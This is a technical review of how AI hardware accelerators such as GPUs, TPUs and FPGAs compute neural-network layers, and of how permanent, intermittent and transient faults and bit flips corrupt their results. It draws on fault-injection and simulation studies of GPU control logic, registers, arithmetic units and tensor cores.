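# Reliability and security of AI hardware accelerators: permanent faults, transient faults and malicious hardware changes

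## How AI accelerators compute and how their faults are described

An AI hardware accelerator is a chip that runs neural networks much faster than an ordinary processor. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which NVIDIA and other companies first made for computer graphics. Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Some operators use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. All of these chips are fast because they do many simple calculations at the same time.

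An AI accelerator can compute wrong results because a circuit has a manufacturing defect or has worn out, because a particle strike has briefly disrupted it, or because someone has tampered with it. The consequences depend on where in the chip the fault occurs, how the chip divides its work and how it represents numbers in bits. *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware* (Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, 2024) surveys accidental faults in GPUs and attacks on FPGAs.

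### From a layer to a matrix multiplication

A neural network is a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, and adds up the products. Write the weights as a matrix A with one row per neuron, and a batch of inputs as a matrix B with one column per input. The work of the whole layer is then a single formula:

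d_ij = Σ_k a_ik · b_kj + c_ij

Here d_ij is the output of neuron i for input j, and c_ij is a constant that training also sets. Engineers call this operation general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, becomes a GEMM when software copies each patch of the image into a column of B. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes large matrix multiplications as the dominant workload when a large language model answers a prompt. Neural networks also perform steps that need less computation between the multiplications, such as the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero.

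Even old networks need many multiplications to classify one image. *Special Session* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021) gives counts of 416,520 for LeNet-5, about 3.7 billion for ResNet-50 and about 15.5 billion for VGG-16. The outputs within a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip can use thousands of multipliers at once.

### How a GPU, a systolic array and an FPGA do the work

A GPU is a collection of small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). NVIDIA's H100 has 132 of them and the newer B200 has 148, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of Google's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Each SM has its own schedulers, registers, arithmetic units and small, fast memory. It runs programs as threads, in groups of 32 called warps. All the threads in a warp execute the same instruction on different data, and a scheduler picks which warp runs next. Each SM also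 has tensor cores, which multiply small matrix tiles in one operation. The SMs share a cache and the main memory, which are both outside them. On data-centre GPUs, the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. Stanford CS149's *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025) contrasts HBM's 1,024-bit connection with the 64-bit memory connection of an ordinary processor.

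To compute a GEMM, the software divides the output matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads on one SM. The threads fetch the matching strips of A and B from main memory into the SM. The tensor cores multiply these strips fragment by fragment and add every product to a running total. When the whole strips have been processed, the threads write the finished tile back to memory.

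NVIDIA changed parts of this design in Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) explains that a single thread now issues each matrix instruction, which a whole warp used to issue together, and that the tensor cores have their own store, called Tensor Memory. These changes matter for the evidence on faults because some of the most detailed work concerns the older design. For example, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulates defects in the circuit design of the H100, which has no Tensor Memory.

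A systolic array, the main computing unit of Google's TPU, does without most of this machinery. It is a grid of cells, each with a multiplier and an adder, and each cell holds one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge. In each clock cycle, every cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from above, and passes the input to the right and the new sum down. Finished sums leave at the bottom. Each column holds the weights of one neuron, as Kundu and colleagues point out, so the last layer of a network that sorts images into ten classes occupies ten columns.

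On an FPGA, the designer builds a circuit for the particular network. Gnad and colleagues describe one for the first layer of an image classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1. The pixels of a 28-by-28 image enter a buffer, one per clock cycle. The buffer has three rows, each as long as the image is wide, and its contents shift by one place every cycle. The last three places of each row together form a 3-by-3 window onto the image. The circuit still multiplies a row of weights by a column of inputs, but a tree of adders can do this by adding or subtracting each of the nine pixels according to its weight. The tree delivers one output value per cycle.

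### Number formats and the effect of one flipped bit

Accelerators store most of these numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. A sign bit s, a group of exponent bits e and a group of mantissa bits m stand for the number

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

where the bias is a fixed offset that makes room for negative powers of two. Most formats reserve the exponent patterns "all zeros" and "all ones" for special cases: zero and very small numbers, and infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero).

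| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Bias | Largest finite value | 0.5 with its top exponent bit flipped | 0.5 with its lowest mantissa bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 127 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.50000006 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 15 | 65,504 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 127 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.5039 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 7 | 448 | 128 | 0.5625 |
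| FP8 E5M2 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 15 | 57,344 | 32,768 | 0.625 |

BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so it keeps FP32's range but loses precision. The two 8-bit formats come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), which recommends E4M3 for weights and the values passed between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. E4M3 has no infinity and uses those bit patterns for larger ordinary numbers.

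In FP16, the number 0.5 has the exponent field 01110, or 14, which represents 2^(14 − 15) = 2^−1. Flipping the field's leading bit gives 11110, or 30, and changes the number to 2^15 = 32,768. In BF16, the exponent field of 0.5 is 01111110, or 126. The same flip gives 254 and changes the number to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping BF16's lowest mantissa bit instead gives 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), or roughly 0.5039, a change of less than one per cent.

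Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out the general rules for BF16. A flipped mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its size, and a flipped sign bit by exactly twice its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p), which for the top bit is 2^128. The direction matters a great deal. A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the number, and the resulting error can never exceed the number's original size. A flip from 0 to 1 has no such limit. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most weights in a trained network are far smaller than that, so the dangerous direction is also the usual one. (In FP16 and BF16, 1.0 turns into infinity, while 2.0 turns into zero.)

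These rules describe how much harm a bit flip does, but not how often each bit flips. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. They found that exponent bits went wrong less often than mantissa bits, which they attributed to the simpler exponent circuits. They also found that single-bit flips made up less than 40 per cent of the bit-flip corruptions. The jump from 0.5 to 10^38 is therefore close to a worst case, and is not typical of a damaged GPU.

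The format in which a model stores its weights doesn't fully determine a fault's effect either. Tensor cores that take BF16 inputs add up the products in FP32, so a fault in the adder corrupts an FP32 number. When a corrupted value is converted to a narrower format, the result depends on the software. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, gives the example of converting 1,000 to E4M3, whose maximum is 448. The convention AMD follows gives 448, while a library for Google's TPUs gives NaN, and the standard permits both. The same fault could therefore produce an ordinary-looking number on one machine and, on another, a NaN that a simple software check would catch.

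### Faults, errors and failures

Most researchers in the field use the vocabulary that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state. A failure happens when the system delivers incorrect service.

Suppose that one wire in a multiplier always reads 0. The fault is dormant as long as the correct value on that wire is also 0. An input that requires a 1 activates the fault and makes the product wrong, which is an error. The error may then disappear. For example, if it changes a neuron's sum from −5 to −3, ReLU outputs zero in both cases. If the error reaches the last layer and the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the system has failed. This chain from fault to error to failure repeats from level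 to level, since a failure of the multiplier is a fault in the SM that contains it.

A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect. Tyagi and colleagues trace these faults to defects missed in factory testing, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and ageing. The usual model is the stuck-at fault, in which one point in the circuit always reads 0 or always reads 1. Other defects only delay a signal. At some voltages and clock frequencies the signal still arrives in time, but at others it arrives too late and the circuit stores the wrong bit.

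An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that produces errors only under some conditions, and those errors can be extremely rare. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. They replayed the same computation that had first raised suspicion and counted how often it failed. On some GPUs every replay failed, while the lowest failure rate was 10^−6 per cent, or one in a hundred million.

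A transient fault is a one-time disturbance, typically caused by a particle, that leaves the circuit undamaged. Its effects can last longer than the disturbance. A flipped weight stays wrong in memory until something overwrites it, and a flipped bit in an FPGA's configuration memory alters the circuit itself until the configuration is reloaded. Older texts may use the terms differently. Avižienis and colleagues, for example, count transient physical faults as "intermittent".

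Researchers determine a fault's effect by comparing a run that contains it with a fault-free run. If the outputs are identical, the fault was masked. If they differ and no check has reported an error, the result is a silent data corruption (SDC). Gnad and colleagues call an SDC tolerable when the numbers differ but the network's answer stays the same, and critical when the classification or detection changes. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is one that the hardware or software detects but cannot correct, and it usually ends in a crash. A hang is a run that doesn't finish. Tung and colleagues counted a run as a hang when it took more than twice its normal time.

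Papers define these outcomes differently. Gnad and colleagues count a crashed program or a frozen operating system as a DUE, while Tung and colleagues count hangs separately and Zheng and colleagues count crashes separately, so two published DUE rates may cover different events. "Critical" is also harder to define for a language model, which produces a long text rather than a single label. Huang and colleagues judge by the model's accuracy on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding. They also make the model always choose its highest-scoring next word fragment, because the usual random choice could make even two fault-free runs differ.

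Even a crash can begin as a silent data corruption (SDC). A training program at ByteDance crashed because two arrays had mismatched sizes. An earlier step had silently written a wrong value into a table that assigned data to parts of the model. The engineers first suspected the code at the point of the crash, but that code was correct.

### Why one fault reaches many results

How far an error spreads depends partly on where it enters the GEMM formula. An error δ in a single weight a_ik shifts every output in row i by δ · b_kj, so with a batch of 1,000 inputs, up to 1,000 outputs are wrong. An error in one input value b_kj corrupts column j, which holds one output for every neuron. An error in the running total of a single d_ij affects only that output until the next layer, where d_ij is an input to every neuron. A corrupted row crosses every column, so after one more layer every output for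 every input in the batch may be wrong.

A large GEMM has far more tiles than a GPU has tensor cores, so each core computes many tiles, and a defect in one core affects many of them. The pattern of wrong results depends on which part is faulty. In simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, a stuck bit in a tensor core produced 3-by-3 patches of wrong values, one in an ordinary arithmetic unit produced scattered outliers, and one in a cache line corrupted an entire row of a matrix. The pattern also depends on the scheduling policy. Gnad and colleagues show that the same faulty tensor core corrupts different sets of outputs under two rules for assigning work to the SMs.

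Faults in control circuits affect the most output, because these circuits direct many threads at once. Tung and colleagues found that faults in an SM's control logic often corrupted between 20 and 75 per cent of the SM's output. Each fault in the arithmetic units did much less damage, but those units take up most of the chip's area, so more faults occur there. Protecting only the control logic would therefore be a mistake.

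In a systolic array, each partial sum passes down through every cell in its column, so one faulty cell can affect every result from that column.

Gnad and colleagues write that a chip with a large area of parallel units is more likely to be hit by radiation, and that its complexity makes a radiation-proof version too expensive to design or run. Buyers in safety-critical fields therefore have to test whether the ordinary commercial product is good enough.

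### Accidents and attacks

Reliability deals with unintended faults and security with those caused by an adversary, but the physical event can be the same in both. A neutron can flip a bit in a memory chip, and so can a hostile program that repeatedly activates the neighbouring memory rows, a technique called Rowhammer. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone heating a memory chip with a hairdryer until its errors break the software's protections. They class an attack as a malicious fault from outside the system, which normally needs a weakness inside the system to succeed.

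For accidental faults, an engineer can estimate risk by multiplying the chance of a fault by the chance that it does harm, so a rare harmful bit among millions of harmless ones contributes little. An attacker who can choose which bit to change will look for the harmful one. Averages from random fault experiments therefore give no assurance against a capable attacker.

Security also covers harm that occurs without a wrong result. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) organises security around confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results stay unaltered) and availability (the system stays usable). Power consumption, for example, varies with the data in a circuit, so an attacker who measures it may recover a user's input even when the accelerator computes everything correctly. Engineers call such a physical clue a side channel. Accelerators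 are somewhat less vulnerable than ordinary processors to attacks that measure timing, because their instructions rarely branch depending on the data and timing tends to reveal only coarse facts, such as how long a whole layer takes.

Lee and colleagues group adversaries by how much of the hardware they can access. Some can reach only the memory outside the accelerator chip and the wires between the two. Others can observe or disturb the chip itself, sometimes remotely. A third group inserts a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, while the chip is being designed or manufactured.

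### Six ways of assessing reliability

Gnad and colleagues divide the methods for studying accidental faults into six categories. The methods differ mainly in how close to the physical circuit they introduce the fault, and each step closer requires more time or access.

Formal evaluation uses only mathematics. The bounds on bit flips in BF16 are a small example. Because these bounds hold for any chip that uses the format, they cannot be used to distinguish a reliable chip from an unreliable one.

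Application-based evaluation flips bits in a model's inputs, its weights or the values passed between layers. Huang and colleagues' tool does this in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, by changing a weight just before the model uses it or a result just after the model computes it. The tool slows the model by only 10 to 15 per cent, which let them test three language models on thirteen tasks. The method is good at showing which layers and bits are most sensitive to errors. It does not capture how the chip distributes the work, and Gnad and colleagues argue that it can represent memory faults at most. Huang and colleagues also use it to imitate faults in arithmetic units, but a single flipped bit is a doubtful substitute for those, because many of the corruptions that Tung and colleagues observed had several wrong bits.

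In software-based assessment, researchers run a program on a real GPU, spreading the work over its hardware, and add code that alters instructions during the run. They must also supply a rule that translates a hardware fault into a wrong instruction result, and the quality of the assessment depends on that rule. The method mostly covers registers, memories and arithmetic units, and has only recently begun to cover some controllers.

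Structural evaluation simulates the circuit itself, either gate by gate or at the register-transfer level, which describes the chip as storage elements and the logic between them. It can reveal the effects of faults in schedulers and other hidden parts. However, manufacturers rarely publish the circuit descriptions this requires, and the simulations are slow. Gnad and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 10,000 days to analyse a GPU running one layer of an image network. Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, had the design of a real product and spent more than three million simulator hours on it, but they still had to shrink the GPU to two SMs and run short test programs instead of a neural network. Coarser simulators run faster but leave out the control logic.

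Physical evaluation exposes a working chip to real disturbances, usually in a particle beam. This method doesn't assume what a fault looks like, and it covers every part of the chip, including those that outsiders cannot model. Its weakness is that an experimenter who sees a wrong output can rarely tell which circuit caused it.

Hybrid methods combine two or more of these. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in small units of the H100, recorded the patterns of wrong bits, and then reproduced those patterns in software during real training runs. This approach lets a study cover both a single gate and a whole language model. Its drawbacks are that anything missing from the recorded patterns is also missing from the later results, and that linking the levels takes considerable engineering effort.

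An injection experiment measures the probability that a fault does harm once it has occurred, but not how often faults occur. That frequency has to come from beam tests or from the records of companies that run thousands of accelerators. A result such as "two per cent of faults were critical" has to be multiplied by the frequency of faults to give a failure rate.

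## Permanent faults in GPUs: from a damaged circuit to a wrong answer

A circuit in a GPU can be damaged during manufacturing or in use. The circuit's function and the data that reach it determine how many calculations go wrong and whether anyone notices.

### Where the damage comes from

Manufacturers test each chip by feeding it input patterns and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. No practical set of patterns exercises every circuit under every condition, so some defects get through. Others, called latent defects, get through because they don't yet cause errors when the chip is tested. For example, a wire may be too thin at one point but still carry its signal. Manufacturers try to make latent defects show up early by running new chips at high temperature and raised voltage.

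Ageing damages circuits that were sound at the start. In bias temperature instability, electric charge collects in a transistor's thin insulating layer while the transistor is held on. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch, so it switches more slowly. Part of this damage reverses when the transistor is turned off. Hot carriers, which are electrons that gain a lot of energy inside a working transistor, can damage the same layer and also slow the transistor down. Oxide breakdown is more abrupt. It happens when defects that have built up in the insulator form a conducting path through it. In electromigration, the flow of electrons pushes metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire.

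*Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 industry roadmap for the claim that device lifetime halves with each new manufacturing generation. At that rate, five generations would cut lifetime by a factor of 32. Designers compensate with safety margins, so the claim is more useful for describing the raw technology than for predicting how long finished chips will last. *New techniques for the Reliability Evaluation of AI-oriented Hardware Accelerators* (Limas Sierra, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that the period of early failures has stayed about the same length, while failures from ageing arrive sooner.

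Whether ageing matters also depends on how long the chip stays in use. *A Multi-level Approach to Evaluate the Impact of GPU Permanent Faults* (Rodriguez Condia, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual life of a GPU as one to two years in gaming or high-performance computing and five to ten years in cars, robots and medical equipment.

Electromigration has a standard formula, which the engineer James Black published in the 1960s:

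MTTF = A · J^(−n) · exp(E_a / kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure of a wire, and J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E_a is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to move. A and n are constants that engineers fit to test data, with n usually between 1 and 2.

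To compare two temperatures at the same current, divide one lifetime by the other. A and J cancel, which leaves

MTTF(T₁) / MTTF(T₂) = exp[(E_a / k) · (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

A typical activation energy for copper wires is 0.9 eV, which makes E_a / k about 10,444 K. If the chip warms from 75 °C to 95 °C (348.15 K to 368.15 K), the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures is 0.000156 per kelvin. The product is 1.63, and exp(1.63) is 5.1. The 20-degree rise therefore shortens the wire's expected life by a factor of about five, for example from ten years to two. This factor is sensitive to the activation energy and is only 3.6 at 0.7 eV. A 20 per cent higher current density also shortens the lifetime, by 31 per cent if n is 2.

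Black's equation explains why cooling matters so much, but it describes only one wire under constant conditions. It can't predict the life of a whole GPU, because a GPU has billions of wires, its temperature changes with its workload, and the other ageing mechanisms have their own formulas.

### Stuck-at faults and delay faults

Nearly all researchers who simulate permanent damage use the stuck-at fault, in which one point in a circuit is stuck at 0 or at 1. A circuit with a thousand such points has two thousand possible stuck-at faults, and a simulator can try them one by one.

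*A Reliability Evaluation Flow for Assessing the Impact of Permanent Hardware Faults* (Deligiannis, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2025) tested permanent faults in four integer multipliers. The inputs were the 10,000 pairs of numbers that three image-classification networks multiplied most often, plus a random set for comparison. In one 32-bit multiplier, 35 per cent of the faults never changed a product. In another 32-bit multiplier, with a different arrangement of gates, only 6 per cent were harmless. A figure for the share of harmless faults in a multiplier therefore means little unless the arrangement of gates is also given.

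The size of the errors depended mostly on the width of the circuit. Average errors reached about 10^19 in the 32-bit multipliers and about 10^4 in the 8-bit ones, even though both were multiplying 8-bit numbers. The product of two 8-bit numbers fits into 16 bits, but a 32-bit multiplier has 64 output bits, and a bit stuck at 1 near the top adds an enormous number to a small product. Unlike a chip with dedicated 8-bit multipliers, a general-purpose GPU that runs an 8-bit network on its wide integer units is exposed to these very large errors.

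The permanent damage in all these simulations caused intermittent errors. Networks repeatedly multiply the same small numbers, and a fault that those numbers don't activate can go a long time without causing an error.

A delay fault makes a signal arrive late. Suppose a GPU runs at 1.5 GHz, so that each clock cycle lasts 667 picoseconds, and the slowest signal in some circuit needs 620 picoseconds to arrive. If ageing slows this path by 8 per cent, the signal needs 670 picoseconds and arrives too late, so the circuit stores the previous value. The result is wrong only if the signal was supposed to change in that cycle. At 1.4 GHz a cycle lasts 714 picoseconds, so the fault has no effect. Bias temperature instability and hot carriers both slow transistors down, so much of the damage from ageing should appear as delay faults long before any point in the circuit is stuck at one value.

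A stuck-at fault cannot easily explain the ByteDance GPUs that failed only in rare replays of the same computation, because a circuit with such a fault would give the same wrong output every time it received the same inputs. Nearly all the experiments below use stuck-at faults, which weakens their evidence because some of the damage found in data centres is less consistent.

### Faults in the units that direct the work

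Before an arithmetic unit can multiply anything, the scheduler picks a warp, the fetch unit retrieves the warp's instruction, and the decoder determines from the instruction's bits which operation to perform and which registers and memory to use. In 2023, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues were the first to measure what permanent faults in these three units do to real programs. They expected the units to age quickly because every instruction passes through them, whereas they measured a 32-bit floating-point unit to be busy for only 10 to 40 per cent of the time.

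The obvious method, simulating the whole GPU gate by gate with one fault in it while it runs a neural network, is too slow. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 10,000 days for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Rodriguez Condia and colleagues report that one set of fault simulations for a single 32-by-32 matrix multiplication takes about eight days, even with a GPU model at the register-transfer level, which is less detailed than the gate level. LeNet needs hundreds of multiplications as well as other steps, which explains the size of the estimate. The 10,000-day figure is only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate, because Gnad and colleagues give the same figure for just one layer.

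The 2023 study avoids the problem by simulating each fault for one instruction at a time and running the rest of the program on a real GPU. The team used FlexGripPlus, an open-source model of an early NVIDIA GPU. They described the scheduler, fetch unit and decoder as gates and kept the rest of the model at the coarser level. They ran 14 small programs, including sorting, image filters and matrix multiplication, and recorded the correct signals at the three units for more than 25,000 executed instructions.

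Next they forced each point in the three units to 0 and to 1, which made 50,044 faults, and replayed the recorded instructions one by one. Many faults had no effect, either because no instruction activated them or because they changed a signal inside the unit but not its output. Between 1.2 and 3.6 per cent froze the GPU. The faults that reached software, meaning that they changed how at least one instruction behaved, made up 30.5 per cent of those in the scheduler, 47.4 per cent in the fetch unit and 49.3 per cent in the decoder.

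The team then examined how each of these faults affected a program. They found 13 kinds of wrong behaviour, which they call error models and sort into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Average result on the real GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (5 models) | Wrong or invalid operation, wrong or invalid register, wrong constant | Crash or hang in 87 to 95 per cent of runs |
| Control flow (1) | Wrong outcome of a condition, so that code runs or is skipped by mistake | Silent corruption in 38 per cent |
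| Parallel management (4) | Wrong thread, warp or block of threads runs; wrong address for a shared resource | Silent corruption in 61 per cent (thread), 54 per cent (warp) and 34 per cent (block) |
| Resource management (3) | Arithmetic lane wrongly on or off; data read from or written to the wrong memory | Varies with the program |

One fault could belong to several models, because different instructions activated it in different ways.

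In the last step, the researchers imitated these errors on a real GPU, an NVIDIA RTX 3070 Ti. Their tool, NVBitPERfi, inserts extra code around a program's machine instructions. To imitate a wrong register, it saves the content of the correct register, lets the instruction run, copies the result to the wrong register and restores the correct register's old content. To imitate a wrong thread, it changes the thread's identifying number. If thread 0 is given the number 8, for example, it repeats thread 8's work and leaves its own share of the output undone. Because the damage is permanent, the tool has to do this at every affected instruction that would have run on the faulty part of the chip. The researchers imitated faults in only one of the blocks into which an SM divides its work.

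They injected 1,000 errors for each of 11 error models into each of 15 programs, 165,000 in total. They didn't need to run the other two models, because an invalid operation always stops the program and a wrong address for a shared resource is equivalent to one of the other errors. The whole study took about 503 hours, including 300 hours of runs on the real GPU. They estimated that simulating the same faults and programs entirely at gate level would have taken 1,242 years.

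On average, 84.2 per cent of the injected errors changed a program's output or stopped it. For LeNet and for YOLOv3, a larger network that finds objects in images, the share was close to 100 per cent under most error models. Both networks use the GPU many times for each image, so a faulty block can affect the result many times. Errors were most often harmless when a program didn't use the affected resource. For instance, a fault in writing to an SM's shared memory had no effect on programs that never write there.

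Multiplying the rates from the two stages suggests that about a quarter of all stuck-at faults in the scheduler, and about two-fifths of those in the fetch unit and decoder, would visibly disturb a program. This estimate is rough because the 84.2 per cent average counts each error model equally, although some are much rarer than others. Scheduler faults tend to corrupt results silently, whereas fetch faults stop the program in more than 90 per cent of cases and decoder faults in about 70 per cent. For a self-driving car, silent errors are worse, because a program crash at least gives a backup system a signal to act on.

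The result for neural networks calls for caution for two reasons. First, the study counted any difference in the output as silent corruption, even a change in the sixth decimal place of a probability, so "close to 100 per cent" is not a rate of wrong answers. Second, the simulated GPU uses the instruction set of NVIDIA's G80, which dates from 2006 and has no tensor cores. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues argue that faults should behave similarly in newer GPUs because the model runs ordinary GPU programs. That is plausible for the list of 13 error models, as any GPU has to choose threads, registers and operations. The argument is weaker for the percentages, because they depend on the arrangement of gates, and the multipliers above show how much this can change them.

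### Faults in registers and arithmetic units

An earlier experiment from the same university did separate wrong answers from harmless changes. In *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022) tested LeNet and AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They injected faults entirely through software, on real GPUs. For a register fault, they forced one bit of one register in one thread to 0 or 1 whenever the program wrote to it. For an arithmetic fault, they flipped one bit in every result from the faulty unit. They injected 16,000 register faults and 29,000 arithmetic faults, always into a single SM.

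| Faulty part | Network and GPU | Crash or hang (DUE) | Wrong class | Output changed, class correct | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | LeNet, Maxwell (1 SM) | 74.76% | 2.73% | 10.01% | 12.48% |
| Registers | LeNet, Ampere (38 SMs) | 64.07% | 0.51% | 16.51% | 18.90% |
| Registers | AlexNet, Ampere (38 SMs) | 63.36% | 2.70% | 15.26% | 18.68% |
| Integer unit | LeNet | 24.82% | 2.21% | 6.38% | 66.58% |
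| Floating-point unit | LeNet | 3.96% | 0.56% | 3.92% | 91.56% |
| Special-function unit | LeNet | 16.93% | 10.37% | 2.98% | 69.71% |

A faulty register usually stopped the program. Registers hold memory addresses as well as data, and one wrong bit in an address can make the program access memory it isn't allowed to use. At most 2.73 per cent of register faults led to a wrong class. The special-function unit, which computes functions such as exponentials, had the highest such rate in the table, at 10.37 per cent (10.30 in the paper's text). This is probably because a classifier uses exponentials in its last step, to turn scores into probabilities, so no later layer can mask an error in that step.

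The two GPUs differ because of their size. The Maxwell chip, on a small board for embedded devices, has one SM, so all the work passes through the damaged part. The Ampere chip can spread the work over 38 SMs, so a wrong value affects a smaller part of the result. A crash in one SM still ends the whole program.

These results look far more reassuring than those for the control units, partly because of the method. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues call their arithmetic figures optimistic because they flipped only a single bit each time. Rodriguez Condia and colleagues tested the same network, LeNet, on an Ampere GPU with faults taken from a gate-level simulation. They recorded the numbers that LeNet passes to the floating-point unit, used them to simulate every stuck-at fault in that unit, and stored the wrong results in tables. Software then looked up these results while the network ran on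 the real GPU. About 10 per cent of the faults changed the predicted class when the program used the unit for additions, 5.4 per cent for multiplications and 15.5 per cent for the combined multiply-and-add instruction, compared with 0.56 per cent in the single-bit experiment. The two studies don't count in exactly the same way, but that can't explain a gap of ten to nearly thirty times.

Faults in integer units had even worse effects. About 97.5 per cent of the faults that affected one common integer addition instruction crashed the program. GPU programs constantly use integer additions to work out where in memory the next number is.

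Limas Sierra's gate-level simulations help explain why most floating-point faults leave the class unchanged. In floating-point multipliers, more than 87.5 per cent of the wrong results were off by less than 1.0. The rare enormous errors, up to 3.2 × 10^38 in an adder, came from the circuits that handle the sign and exponent and from those that round the result. However, half of the tests used inputs between −1 and 1, where even an error of 0.9 could exceed the correct result.

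### NVIDIA's simulation of a data-centre GPU

Tung and colleagues could use NVIDIA's own design, while the academic studies had to work with an open-source model of an old GPU or with assumptions about what a fault does. Each of their 63 micro-benchmarks performs one kind of operation, such as an addition or a GEMM, in one number format with one set of inputs. They picked points at random across the logic of an SM, then discarded the faults that a benchmark could not activate, which left 1,507 of 6,925 faults in one typical benchmark. The simulations produced about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 cases of a crash, a hang or a detected error.

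The silent corruptions contained about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.68 per cent were zeros that should have been other numbers, 1.01 per cent were NaN or infinity, and the remaining 48.31 per cent looked like ordinary numbers. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip events here, whereas in an earlier study of Alibaba's ordinary processors they made up 72 to 98 per cent.

The type of wrong value depended on where the fault was. Faults in control logic mostly produced zeros, because they stopped whole operations. Faults in caches and data buffers mostly produced ordinary wrong numbers. NaN and infinity were rare everywhere, but tensor cores produced more of them than other units did. They were rare because most number formats represent them with every exponent bit set to 1, and the exponent of a typical number is several bit flips away from that.

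Many programs check for NaN and infinity because the check takes little computation. It would detect only about one wrong value in a hundred, but it could detect a larger share of faults, because a fault that corrupts thousands of values needs to produce only one NaN to trigger the check. The published percentages count wrong values, not faults, so a control fault that corrupts half of an output counts as much as thousands of small arithmetic faults. Estimating how often a check would detect a damaged GPU requires the numbers per fault.

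The zeros come partly from the experiment, because the output memory contained only zeros before each run. If a fault prevented a thread from writing its result, the zero stayed and counted as a wrong value. Neural network software often reuses memory without clearing it, in which case a skipped write would leave a number from an earlier calculation. That number would look normal and be harder to spot than a block of zeros. A tool that copies NVIDIA's 50.68 per cent into a simulated language model would therefore probably insert too many zeros.

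The small size of the simulated GPU also affects the numbers. It has two SMs, so one completely broken SM corrupts half of the output. On an H100 with 132 SMs, it would corrupt less than one per cent if the work is spread evenly.

The study also left out delay faults and accidental connections between wires, because commercial simulators generally don't support them at this scale. Tung and colleagues argue that any local fault travels through the same wires to the same outputs, and so leaves a similar pattern of errors. This is reasonable for the shape of the errors, but it doesn't cover their frequency, because a slow wire fails only in some cycles. The micro-benchmarks are also not neural networks, so we can't tell from the results how many of these faults would change a model's answer, or how they would affect training, where errors can carry over from one step to the next.

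### Where the errors land in a matrix

A wrong GEMM output usually contains more than one wrong number. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, the wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory, for example every 16 places for faults in tensor cores and every 4 for faults in the ordinary arithmetic units with 32-bit numbers. The intervals are regular because threads take turns on the same circuits in a fixed order.

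Limas Sierra traced this order inside a tensor core with a simulator modelled on NVIDIA's Volta and Ampere designs. The core consists of small units that each multiply four pairs of numbers and add the products. The simulated SM has 32 of these units and computes a tile of 16 by 16 numbers, so each unit computes 8 of the 256 results. A fault in one unit typically corrupted between two and seven results and never more than eight. The corrupted results formed stripes or diagonal clusters, always in the same places for the same unit. Others found 3-by-3 patches for the H100 instead, presumably because that design divides the work differently.

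About 97 per cent of the faults in this simulation silently corrupted at least one result, across two number formats. That is much higher than the rates for single multipliers, and again the method explains some of the difference. Limas Sierra placed faults only on the units' inputs, outputs and internal registers, which excludes faults that a unit's own gates would have masked. He counted NaN and infinity as detected errors, whereas NVIDIA's team counted them as silent.

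Faults that disturb several threads cause larger groups of errors. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports neutron-beam experiments on transient faults, in which square blocks of errors came from disturbances in scheduling or in several threads of one SM.

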